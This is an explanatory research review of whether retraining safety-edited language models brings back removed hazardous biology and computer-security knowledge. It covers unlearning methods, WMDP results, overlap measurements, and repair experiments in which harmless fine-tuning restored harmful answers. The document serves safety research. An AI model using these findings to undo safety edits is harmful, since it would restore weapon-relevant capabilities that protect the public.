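# Whether repairing a safety-edited AI model restores the knowledge that was removed

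## What safety edits remove, what they damage and how the damage is repaired

Large language models learn from text, some of which could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Developers can keep such material out of the training data, which is known as data filtering, or they can make a safety edit, which is any change to a trained model meant to remove hazardous knowledge or block access to it. Safety edits usually do some damage. For example, a model that loses its knowledge of dangerous viruses tends to lose some harmless virology too, which gives its developer a reason to train it again.

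Suppose a developer edits a model to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The edited model fails the hazard test, as intended, but it also does worse on biology that any student would need. The developer trains it further on harmless biology until its score on ordinary biology recovers, then releases it without repeating the hazard test. The hazardous knowledge may have come back too, even though the new training text contained none of it. This is called benign relearning.

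*Less is More* (2026) identifies two common problems with recent methods for removing knowledge from language models: the model loses abilities outside the target, and further training can bring back the removed knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that developers often train language models further once they are in use.

### Weights, forget sets and reference models

A language model consists of weights, typically billions of numbers that turn input text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less text. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can fine-tune it.

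Unlearning is the kind of safety edit that tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest, through further training or direct changes to the weights. The forget set is the material whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain set is the material whose knowledge should stay. In principle the retain set is everything else in the training data, but researchers can't train on all of that again, so they use a sample. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds its sample from general text and text close to the forget set, which for hazardous biology means harmless academic writing. The second part covers harmless knowledge from the same field as the forget set, which may be called adjacent knowledge.

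To judge whether an edit worked, researchers would ideally compare the edited model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. This is the reference model, and it shows what true absence looks like. (Many papers call it the retrained model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use "reference model" for the unedited original, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

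A reference model is expensive to train, and it is harder to use as a standard than it sounds. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) puts the field's phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks because models generalise. A developer can delete every record of a phone number, retrain, and still have a model that might produce the number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. Similarly, a model trained only on ordinary biology may answer some hazardous questions correctly, so it can score above the level of guessing even though the hazardous material was never in its training data.

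Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often use a substitute. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), for example, uses a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. But a substitute can inherit a great deal from its earlier training. In a study of image classifiers, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that "forgotten" information was highly recoverable even in models retrained without it, when the retraining had started from an already trained network.

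### How the main kinds of edit work

The oldest approach is to run training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which for each stretch of text is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the words that followed. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, so *p* falls. The rationale is that raising the loss should roughly undo the learning that came from lowering it.

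Because −log *p* has no upper limit, training can keep increasing it after there is nothing left to forget. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that once *p* is almost zero, each further step still changes the weights about as much as before, so the model moves away from its starting point at a steady rate. In their experiments, general ability quickly fell to zero and the answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

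GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the loss on the forget set while lowering the loss on the retain set through ordinary training, and a coefficient sets the balance between the two. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes it as a very common technique. It protects roughly what the retain set covers, so much depends on what the developer includes there.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forgetting term. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by using only the worse answers and treating every forget-set answer as one of them. Let *r* be the edited model's probability for such an answer divided by the original model's probability for it. The loss for that answer is (2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive constant. At the start *r* is 1. As *r* approaches zero, the loss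 levels off and its gradient shrinks, so text that the model has already forgotten has little further effect on the weights. Zhang and colleagues show that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent, and that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes a model's representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the two parts of the method. One pushes the representations of forget-set text towards a random direction, and the other keeps the representations of retain-set text close to those in the original model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, explains that if all forget-set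 text ends up with the same representation, the later layers receive the same input for every forget-set question, so the model has to answer them all alike. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described an early form of RMU, called CUT, which pushed representations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding of the subject.

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline hazardous requests. Li and colleagues call it the primary safeguard against misuse.

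Refusal training is meant only to block access to knowledge by making the model decline requests, so its developer need not assume that the knowledge is gone. The other four edits are meant to remove it. Zhang and colleagues aim for a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data, and Li and colleagues write that their edit does more than mask the information superficially. Other researchers make weaker claims for the same methods. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) classes GradDiff and NPO as methods that suppress knowledge. Bogen and colleagues go further and argue that most of what is called unlearning in generative AI only makes unwanted outputs less likely, and has more in common with the training that shapes how a model behaves.

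### What the tests measure and what the edits damage

One of the two multiple-choice tests that recur in this research is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 4,157 questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Li and colleagues, who built it, could not publish truly dangerous questions, so they asked about precursors to the dangerous material, its components and closely related topics, and had experts remove anything sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private check. Models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the edit, which is decent evidence that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge. It measures only knowledge, so a model with a high score may still be unable to turn what it knows into a working plan.

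Researchers use MMLU, a general-knowledge test across many school and university subjects, to measure collateral damage, which is the loss of harmless ability that a safety edit causes. Both tests offer four answers to each question, so blind guessing gets 25%, and a model that scores 27% on WMDP does little better than guessing.

The CUT edit looked precise on these tests. Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the hazardous biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on computer security, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. Three earlier methods left the biology score at 45% or higher and lowered the MMLU score by between 5 and 17 points.

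However, the average MMLU score masked sharp drops in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set. Scores for college biology and college computer science held up. The virology and computer security questions are introductory, so a model that fails them has lost knowledge useful to students, nurses and system administrators. Li and colleagues did not attempt the edit on chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

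Later work found the same pattern on a narrower scale. Peleg and colleagues used an existing set of training questions to make a small model unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster, then tested it on related knowledge. After RMU, the model's general knowledge score fell only from 86% to 84%, but its score on harmless facts about the shuttle itself fell from 44% to zero. The damage extended to spelling. When asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, while the RMU-edited model repeated the word "Answer" over and over.

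In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless questions that standard tests leave out. They report that, in the worst case, an edited model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test questions, although the original model could answer them. They designed the questions to find such gaps, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one. It does show that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that an edited model is undamaged. In *Forgetting-MarI*, for example, gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge scored higher on MMLU than every other method, even though the resulting model had become very bad at predicting ordinary encyclopedia text.

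A developer who checks only MMLU scores may see no damage and attempt no repair. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) addresses this gap by extending WMDP with boundary questions, which are harmless but close in meaning to the hazardous material. Better tests of collateral damage will presumably lead to more repair.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

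Whether repair is risky depends on whether the edit hid the knowledge or removed it. Knowledge is hidden if the weights still encode it but the model no longer produces it in the usual test. It is removed if the weights no longer encode it, so the model would have to be taught it again. Either can result in a low WMDP score. Deeb and Roger observed in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) that it was still unclear which of the two unlearning achieved.

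Li and colleagues tried to determine whether their own edit had removed knowledge or only hidden it by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to read the right answer off the model's internal representations. At every layer the probe did only slightly better than guessing. This rules out the simplest kind of hiding, in which the model works out the answer internally and then withholds it. But the weights that once produced the answer may still be there and no longer receive usable input, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that scrambles representations partway through the network.

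Later evidence leans towards the view that these edits hide knowledge rather than remove it. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which information could still be recoverable even though standard tests suggested the model had forgotten it. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on the computer-security part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares edited models with a population of reference models to account for differences between retrained models. In many cases, the edited models' internal representations differed from the reference models' by more than the retrained models differed from each other.

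In the Challenger experiment, direct questions drew out one of the 25 target facts after RMU. When Peleg and colleagues also counted indirect questions, which describe the event without naming it, the number rose to 20. So the edit had wiped out the model's answers about the harmless shuttle while most of the target facts could still be retrieved. Some of the harmless facts may also have been hidden rather than erased. If so, a repair would only need to restore access to them, not teach them again, and in a real case that might restore access to hazardous facts too. This is still a conjecture, and its plausibility depends on how much harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap inside a model.

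### Kinds of repair

Repair is any later step meant to restore harmless ability lost through a safety edit. The most common form is further training on the retain set or on general text, and many unlearning methods include it. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024), for example, proposes a "repairing" process that fine-tunes the model on the remaining data when many deletions have degraded it. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), most entries in the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had an "erase" phase followed by a "repair" phase, and most of the repair phases simply trained on the retain set. Any test of the finished model covers repair that is part of the method, but not repair done after the model has passed its hazard test, perhaps by a different team or company.

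While designing their edit, Li and colleagues collected retain sets specific to biology and computer security, which should have protected the adjacent knowledge. But they found that the edit worked better with a retain set very different from the forget set, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge", so they used general Wikipedia text. They link this choice to the loss of virology and computer security knowledge described above. The remark about relearning is weak evidence, because it is a single clause with no measurements. Still, it is an early sign, from the developers of a leading method, of the central difficulty, which is that protecting harmless biology can conflict with keeping hazardous biology out.

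A second form of repair moves the weights part of the way back towards their original values. According to *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), which studies the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does, this restores lost abilities with little compute but also undoes the change that the fine-tuning was meant to make.

The third form applies to refusals. A model trained to decline hazardous requests may also decline a nurse's question about infection control, so the developer trains it further to refuse less. The model never lost the knowledge, so it has nothing to relearn. But if this training goes too far, the model starts to answer some of the hazardous requests it was meant to decline.

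### The recovered share

To compare experiments with different models and tests, it helps to express the return of knowledge as a fraction of what the edit took away. The recovered share is the rise in the forget-set score after later training, divided by the fall that the edit had caused:

recovered share = (score after later training − score after the edit) ÷ (score before the edit − score after the edit)

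In an invented example, a model scores 70 on a hazard test, 30 after a safety edit and 50 after a repair. The edit removed 40 points and the repair restored 20, so the recovered share is one half. The 25 points that a guesser would get cancel out in both subtractions, so they do not affect the result. Abro and Tahir use a score of the same form for harmless abilities, which they call the percentage healed.

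The recovered share is unreliable when the score fell only slightly. If an edit lowers a score by two points and the next test comes out two points higher by chance, the recovered share is 100%, but this doesn't show that the repair worked. Abro and Tahir therefore count an ability as damaged only if its score fell by at least three points.

A large recovered share also has two possible explanations. The later training may have uncovered hidden knowledge, or it may have taught the model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning introduce substantial new information and so partly re-teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. A reference model that never saw the forget set can help to tell the two apart, because it has no hidden knowledge to uncover. If it gains as much as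 the edited model from the same later training, that training probably taught the knowledge to both models.

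## Measurements of how far harmless and hazardous knowledge overlap in biology and computer security

Safety edits do most of their damage to knowledge close to the forget set, perhaps because harmless and hazardous knowledge of the same field overlap. The more they overlap, the harder it would be to repair the harmless knowledge without restoring the hazardous knowledge.

Harmless and hazardous knowledge could overlap in subject matter, where the same facts serve harmless and harmful ends. They could also overlap in the model, which may use the same weights for both even where the facts differ. Researchers can judge overlap in subject matter by reading texts and questions, but they need to measure the weights to judge overlap in the model.

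### Where the line runs

Li and colleagues designed WMDP by sorting knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general biology and general computer security, which an edit should leave alone. The highest is knowledge of the hazards themselves, such as bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The middle level is knowledge a person would need to produce those hazards, such as expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. WMDP tests only this middle level, on the theory that removing it also puts the highest level out of reach.

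Someone has to choose where one level ends and the next begins, because expertise in a subject builds gradually. Virology belongs to the lowest level as an introductory course and to the middle level as expertise, with no clear boundary between them. The choice can be disputed. For example, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions in WMDP concern viral vector research, which has uses in gene therapy. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits, but they judged that wide public access to this knowledge would bring little value and could do harm. A hospital that develops gene therapies might well disagree with that judgment.

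Li and colleagues assembled the biology forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and a paper on a dangerous topic also contains a good deal of ordinary biology. An edit that suppresses everything in such papers will damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology even if the model stores the two kinds of knowledge separately, so this damage is weak evidence that the two overlap inside the model.

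Ko and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to write harmless questions close to the forget set of biology papers. They started with 1,000 questions based on keywords from the papers, then discarded invalid questions and any that might be answerable from the forget set, which left 105. When they did the same with a forget set of general harmful requests, about topics such as drugs and weapons, 161 of 200 questions remained. They think the difference probably comes from the large amount of benign text in the biology papers. The filter also removed badly written questions, so the figures don't measure overlap alone, but they suggest that much of the harmless knowledge close to the biology forget set is also in it.

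### How TRIAGE measures overlap in the weights

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examines whether an edit's effects inside the model are limited to the targeted knowledge. The study applied 12 unlearning methods to four open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. TRIAGE, the paper's evaluation framework, compares three bodies of text. Forget text covers the knowledge to remove. Adjacent text covers knowledge from the same field that should stay, which for WMDP means general bioscience and programming material. Generic text comes from Wikipedia.

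The main measurement is sensitivity. Suppose someone changes a single weight very slightly and checks how much the model's prediction loss on a text changes. If the loss changes a lot, the model's predictions for that text depend heavily on that weight. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this rate of change for each weight in the model's main layers, square it, and average the squares over many samples of text. The result is a long list with one sensitivity for each weight. They make one list before the edit and another after it, and then calculate:

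sensitivity shift = size of the difference between the two lists ÷ size of the original list × 100%

The size of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A shift of zero means that each weight matters as much for the text as it did before the edit. A large shift means that the edit changed how the model handles the text, but it doesn't prove that the model lost the knowledge, as Ataee and Triantafillou point out.

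The adjacency gap is the shift on forget text minus the shift on adjacent text. A positive gap means the edit changed the model more on the text it targeted than on neighbouring text.

Ataee and Triantafillou use the shifts to put each edited model in one of four classes:

- **No-op:** every shift is below 1.5%, so the edit did almost nothing.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on generic text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts.
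- **Partially localized:** the edit had an effect, did not disrupt generic text to that extent, and left a positive adjacency gap.
- **Collateral dominant:** the same, but with a gap of zero or below.

They chose the threshold of 0.75 after seeing the results. None of their active edits on WMDP had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range would have sorted the edits into the same classes.

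### What the measurements show

The table shows the sensitivity shifts for seven of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and NPO is adapted from DPO, a preference-training method.

| Edit | Forget text | Adjacent text | Generic text | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partially localized |
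| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | Collateral dominant |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | Collateral dominant |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | Collateral dominant |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | Collateral dominant |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | Globally destructive |
| GradDiff | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | Globally destructive |

RMU barely affected generic text, but it changed the model almost as much for adjacent text as for forget text. Comparing only the forget text with Wikipedia would have made the edit look precise. The adjacency gap is about one percentage point, with margins of error of 0.32 points on the forget figure and 1.19 points on the adjacent figure, so the gap may not be real. Yet RMU was the only one of the 12 methods to reach the partially localized class on this model. Of the five methods not in the table, three did almost nothing and two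 were globally destructive.

The RMU gap also comes entirely from computer security, where the shift was 8.12% on forget text and 6.06% on adjacent text. In biology, the shifts were 5.98% and 6.03%. A robustness check in the same paper, on the same model and also in biology, found shifts of 5.66% and 4.81%. The two biology results differ by more than their stated margins of error, so a gap of this size is weak evidence either way.

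With NPO, SimNPO and DPO, the shift on adjacent text was roughly double the shift on forget text. However, each shift is a percentage of the original sensitivities for that body of text, so the same absolute change would give a larger percentage for the adjacent text if its original sensitivities were smaller.

RMU's class varied by model. It was partially localized on both Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four. NPO, SimNPO and DPO were collateral dominant on all four. The Qwen results are hard to interpret because two of them are difficult to reconcile. After NPO, the model was extremely bad at predicting forget text, yet it answered 83.0% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, slightly more than the 81.5% before the edit.

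The shifts depend on the method as well as on the model. Ataee and Triantafillou measured overlap more directly in two of the models before any edit. They listed the most sensitive weights for each body of text and counted how many the lists had in common. Among the 100,000 most sensitive weights in Llama-3.1-8B, the share that forget text had in common with adjacent text was 11.9 percentage points higher than the share it had in common with generic text. In Zephyr the difference was 8.5 points. With shorter lists it ranged from 1.2 to 16.5 points. Both models therefore rely on some of the same weights for hazardous and adjacent material, beyond those they use for text in general. The differences are mostly modest, though, and a weight that matters for two texts need not hold the same knowledge for both.

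Results on a different kind of forget set suggest that the overlap depends partly on how the model learned the material. In MUSE-Books, researchers fine-tune a model on books set in one fictional universe and then make it unlearn some of the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO shifted sensitivity by 13.29% on the forget text but only 0.03% on adjacent text from the same universe. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest, but have not demonstrated, that this is because recent fine-tuning changes a fairly narrow part of the model, whereas a model learns biology and computer security throughout its original training. If they are right, experiments that remove recently added facts will overstate how selectively edits remove real hazardous knowledge.

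### Damage that standard tests miss

A change in sensitivity need not change a model's answers. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the adjacency gap with a similar gap in test scores, which is the percentage fall on hazardous questions minus the percentage fall on adjacent ones. Across the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the two gaps were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). DPO, for example, had a shift of 17.82% on adjacent text, but the model's score on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. The internal change may have been harmless, or the multiple-choice questions may have missed the damage.

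Ko and colleagues looked for damage that such questions miss by searching for "knowledge holes", which are valid questions that the original model answers well, the edited model answers badly, and the forget set does not answer. They asked for written answers, which another language model graded from 1 to 10. Answers graded 1 were typically incomplete or gibberish.

Some of the questions were written from keywords in the forget set, without reference to any edited model. On these questions, 45.7% of the answers from the published version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had edited with RMU received a grade of 1, compared with none of the original model's answers. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%. The edited model could not coherently answer one question about how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry.

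Ko and colleagues found further holes by rewarding a separate language model for writing valid questions that the edited model answered poorly. The 98.7% figure comes from these questions and is a worst case, because they kept only questions the edited model had already failed. The 45.7% figure is a better guide to the damage near the forget set, though it is based on only 105 questions.

The question-writing model was free to move far from biology, but for the RMU edit it ended up writing questions similar to those that came from the keywords. Ko and colleagues suggest that RMU mostly erases specialised knowledge and leaves general abilities intact. That would fit the TRIAGE results on Llama-3.1-8B, where RMU had a large effect on adjacent text and almost none on Wikipedia.

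They also tested three edits aimed at general harmful requests, on a different model. Depending on the edit, between 31.7% and 75.2% of the answers to the keyword questions received the lowest grade. The damage therefore isn't limited to RMU or to biology.

### Biology and computer security compared

Ataee and Triantafillou also report test scores by subject, which allow a comparison of the two fields. The table gives scores on Llama-3.1-8B. The first row covers the three no-op edits, which left the model almost unchanged and so stand in for the original model. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

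| Edit | Hazardous biology | College biology | Virology | Hazardous computer security | General computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op edits | 70% | 77–78% | 53–54% | 43–44% | 79–82% |
| RMU | 33% | 74% | 49% | 26% | 58% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 27% | 71% | 31% | 26% | 32% |
| NPO | 53% | 76% | 54% | 28% | 58% |
| SimNPO | 50% | 76% | 51% | 27% | 48% |
| DPO | 64% | 75% | 53% | 39% | 70% |

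RMU brought both hazard scores most of the way down to the level of guessing. The model's virology score fell by about 4 or 5 points, which could be chance on a test of 166 questions, but its general computer security score fell by more than 20. Adaptive-RMU removed slightly more of the hazardous biology, and the virology score also fell almost to the level of guessing. The score in college biology, which is further from the forget set, fell by only about 6 points. So in biology, an edit could lower the hazard score to some extent without much loss in virology, the closest harmless subject. In computer security, every edit that brought the hazard score below 30% also lowered the general computer security score by at least 20 points.

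The comparison is limited to one model and one set of edits, and the general computer security test has only 100 questions. The original model scored 70% on hazardous biology but only 44% on hazardous computer security. NPO lowered both scores by about 17 points, which removed most of the model's above-chance score in hazardous computer security but well under half of it in hazardous biology. It is therefore not fair to compare NPO's zero loss in general virology with its loss of more than 20 points in general computer security. The RMU comparison is fairer, because RMU removed most of the measured hazardous knowledge in both fields.

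There is also good reason to expect more overlap in computer security than in biology. To fix a flaw in a program, a programmer has to read the code, work out which inputs make it misbehave and understand why. An attacker needs the same understanding, and differs mainly in exploiting the flaw instead of patching it. In WMDP, 1,090 of the 2,225 questions on computer security ask the model to review code or interpret network traffic, which defenders do every day. By contrast, some hazardous biology is specialised knowledge that a student or a nurse would rarely need.

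Li and colleagues warned that unlearning in computer security may harm defenders as much as attackers. They proposed controlling access instead of relying on a more precise edit. The developer would give the public an edited model and let approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, use the original. Approved users would then not need a repaired model, but the developer would have to check who they are and what they intend. The approach also works only if the developer keeps the original weights private.

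### From overlap to restoration

Overlap makes it plausible that repairing a model would restore hazardous knowledge, but it does not show that this happens. Training on harmless text might strengthen only what the model needs for harmless questions, even if some of the same weights also matter for hazardous ones. Researchers can study this more closely in small networks where they can see which features serve both kinds of knowledge. For large models, they have to train the edited model further and test whether the hazardous knowledge returns.

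Ataee and Triantafillou trained their edited models on a small amount of forget-set text and tested them again. The results show which kinds of knowledge return together, but they don't test benign relearning because the text contains the removed material. In the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B, the hazardous biology score rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost reaching the original model's 69.8%. The score on a small set of adjacent biology questions rose from 60.0% to 77.5%, and the score on adjacent computer security questions rose from 50% to 75%, both exactly matching the original model's scores. The score on other subjects barely changed. Adaptive-RMU gave a similar result, with both adjacent scores again returning to their original levels.

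In these models, training on hazardous material also restored the harmless knowledge around it. A repair would work in the opposite direction, from harmless text to hazardous knowledge. The effect could well be weaker, because papers on hazardous biology contain ordinary biology, while harmless textbooks do not contain hazardous material in the same way.

Among the eight Llama-3.1-8B models that had not collapsed, Ataee and Triantafillou found a correlation of 0.76 between the size of the sensitivity shift on forget text and the later rise in the hazard score. This correlation is little help in judging which edits would hold up better, because a model that loses more has more to regain. The share recovered hardly differed among the models edited with RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO, which all regained about 95% or more of what they had lost.

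The globally destructive edits appeared to resist this training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three edited models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained regained at most 1.2 points on the hazardous questions, because they could no longer answer questions of any kind. Gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B was an exception. It had lowered the model's score on general subjects from 60.4% to 26.3% and its average hazard score from about 55% to 25%. After further training, the model recovered from this collapse and its hazard score rose by 16.5 points, about 55% of what it had lost.

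This case shows how hard it can be to tell a general repair from the return of particular knowledge. Before the further training, the gradient ascent and GradDiff versions of Zephyr had the same score as each other on each hazard test, as they would if both always chose the same letter. A model that does this fails the test even if its weights still encode the hazardous knowledge, and in that case its score will rise once it can handle multiple-choice questions again.

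Ko and colleagues came closer to testing a real repair. They took an edited model that no longer gave harmful answers to the requests in its forget set, and trained it further on only the harmless questions it had failed. When they trained it on answers to those questions, its average grade on the keyword questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, and the proportion of harmful answers rose from zero to 10%. When they instead trained it to match the original model's output probabilities on the same questions, the average grade rose to 7.2, but the proportion of harmful answers rose to 90%.

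The two repairs restored about the same amount of harmless ability, yet one brought back nine times as many harmful answers as the other. A possible reason is that the original model's probabilities carry more information than a written answer does, so matching them makes the edited model more like the original in other respects too. The experiment did not test this explanation. It used a forget set of only 50 harmful requests, and it counted harmful answers, which depend on a model's tendency to refuse as well as on its knowledge. The experiment is direct evidence that a repair with harmless questions can undo a safety edit, but not that hazardous biology or computer security knowledge would return in the same way.

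Ko and colleagues also tried to protect the harmless knowledge during the edit instead of restoring it afterwards. They added some of the failed questions to the retain set, edited the original model again, and repeated the process twice with newly found failures. No harmful answers returned in any round. The share of keyword questions given the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1% in the first round, rose to 65.2% in the second, and fell to 27.6% in the third. After every round, a new search found questions that the edited model could not answer.

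## Evidence from small networks whose knowledge can be read directly

When Ko and colleagues repaired an edited model, harmful answers came back, but nobody can read a language model's weights well enough to see what the repair changed. Researchers can read the weights of a very small network that well. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of weights, erased one piece of knowledge from each, trained them again and tracked the weights throughout. The erased knowledge often returned, even when the later training included no example of it.

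### How a clause appears in the weights

Each network learns a logical formula whose variables are either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause is a group of variables and holds when all of them are true. The network should answer "true" if at least one clause holds. A typical formula has 16 variables in four clauses of four.

Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a concept, loosely like a topic that a language model knows about. This lets them specify exactly what the network knows, erase one clause, test the others separately and find each clause in the weights.

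*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) shows how to find the clauses in a network's weights. These networks have a layer of neurons between the input and the output, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs. "Positive" neurons push the output towards "true". The variables of a clause have almost the same weight on each positive neuron, and the positive neurons where that weight is above zero form the clause's code. In one network with two-variable clauses, the code for the clause that joins variables 3 and 11 was neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. When both variables are true, all six neurons respond strongly and the network answers "true".

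The codes overlap, which can cause false signals. Neuron 6 also served the clause for variables 9 and 13 and the clause for variables 5 and 12, while neuron 4 served four clauses. Variables 3 and 4 belong to different clauses, but both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4, so they produce a weak signal for "true" when both are true. "Negative" neurons, which push the output towards "false", offset such signals. If the network had trained on enough examples, Adler and colleagues could almost always work out the whole formula by pairing the variables with the most similar first-layer weights.

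### Which clauses came back

Kodama and colleagues compared three ways to erase a target clause. One is gradient ascent on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a new network, which starts from random weights, to imitate the original on examples that leave out the target clause. (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies the same idea to language models.)

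They tuned each method so that the network recognised no examples of the target clause but still recognised the other clauses as well as possible. They then retrained the networks on examples of the target clause, of all clauses, or of only the non-target clauses. Training on only the non-target clauses is the closest match to repairing a language model with harmless text. They counted the target clause as recovered if the network recognised 80% of its examples within 60 passes through the training data (epochs). If the erasure had reduced recognition to zero, this is a recovered share of at least 0.8.

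The table shows how often the target clause returned, with the median number of epochs in brackets. In the last column, some variables appear in more than one clause.

| Erasure method | Target clause | All clauses | Non-target clauses | Non-target clauses, shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7) | 100% (9) | 46% (37) | 83% (25) |
| Task vector | 100% (10) | 100% (10) | 83% (14) | 100% (6) |
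| Distillation | 100% (17) | 0% | 0% | 6% (59) |

After later training on non-target clauses alone, the target clause returned in 46% of the gradient-ascent cases and 83% of the task-vector cases, but never after distillation. The distilled networks had never trained on the target clause, so they serve as a rough substitute for a reference model. Since the same later training did not teach them the target clause, the other networks had probably kept some knowledge of it.

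The comparison has a weakness, however, because the distilled networks also failed to learn the target clause when trained on all clauses, including that one. Kodama and colleagues suggest that another clause does not fit easily into a distilled network's new code. Distilled networks may therefore be unusually slow to learn, as well as having no hidden knowledge to recover.

Return was more common when clauses shared variables. This fits the suspicion that harmless and hazardous knowledge are harder to separate when they overlap.

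The 80% threshold counts only correct detections, and the published recovery figures leave out false alarms. A network that had simply started answering "true" more often, whatever the input, would also pass. That explanation is less likely because the same training did not raise the distilled networks above the threshold.

### How far each erasure moved the weights

Kodama and colleagues compared each network's weights before and after erasure using cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For formulas without shared variables, the distance after gradient ascent was 0.000 on positive neurons and 0.002 on negative neurons. It was 0.004 and 0.017 after the task-vector method, and 1.013 and 0.989 after distillation. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method therefore left the code for the clause almost intact, even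 though the network no longer recognised the clause.

The tuning probably contributed to this, since it favoured edits that disturbed the other clauses as little as possible. Developers of safety edits also try to limit collateral damage.

The large distance after distillation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks that learned the same formula from different random starts would probably also be far apart when compared neuron by neuron. The clause did not return, which is better evidence that distillation left it out.

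Networks that give the same answers can thus respond very differently to further training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove a related result in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* If an edited model and a retrained one give the same outputs but rely on different features, a single training step on the final layer can make their outputs differ. They also cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues that links weight distance to the return of knowledge in image classifiers.

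### Chance drift and directed reversal

Kodama and colleagues suggest two reasons why a clause returns even when the later training doesn't include it. One is chance drift. If an edit barely changes the weights, almost any further training might move them to a point where the network recognises the clause again.

Research on language models offers some support for this idea. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their values after unlearning. The model behaved much like the original for much of the way, and strong forgetting appeared only past a certain point. If an edited model lies just beyond such a point, moving its weights slightly back toward their original values could restore much of what it forgot.

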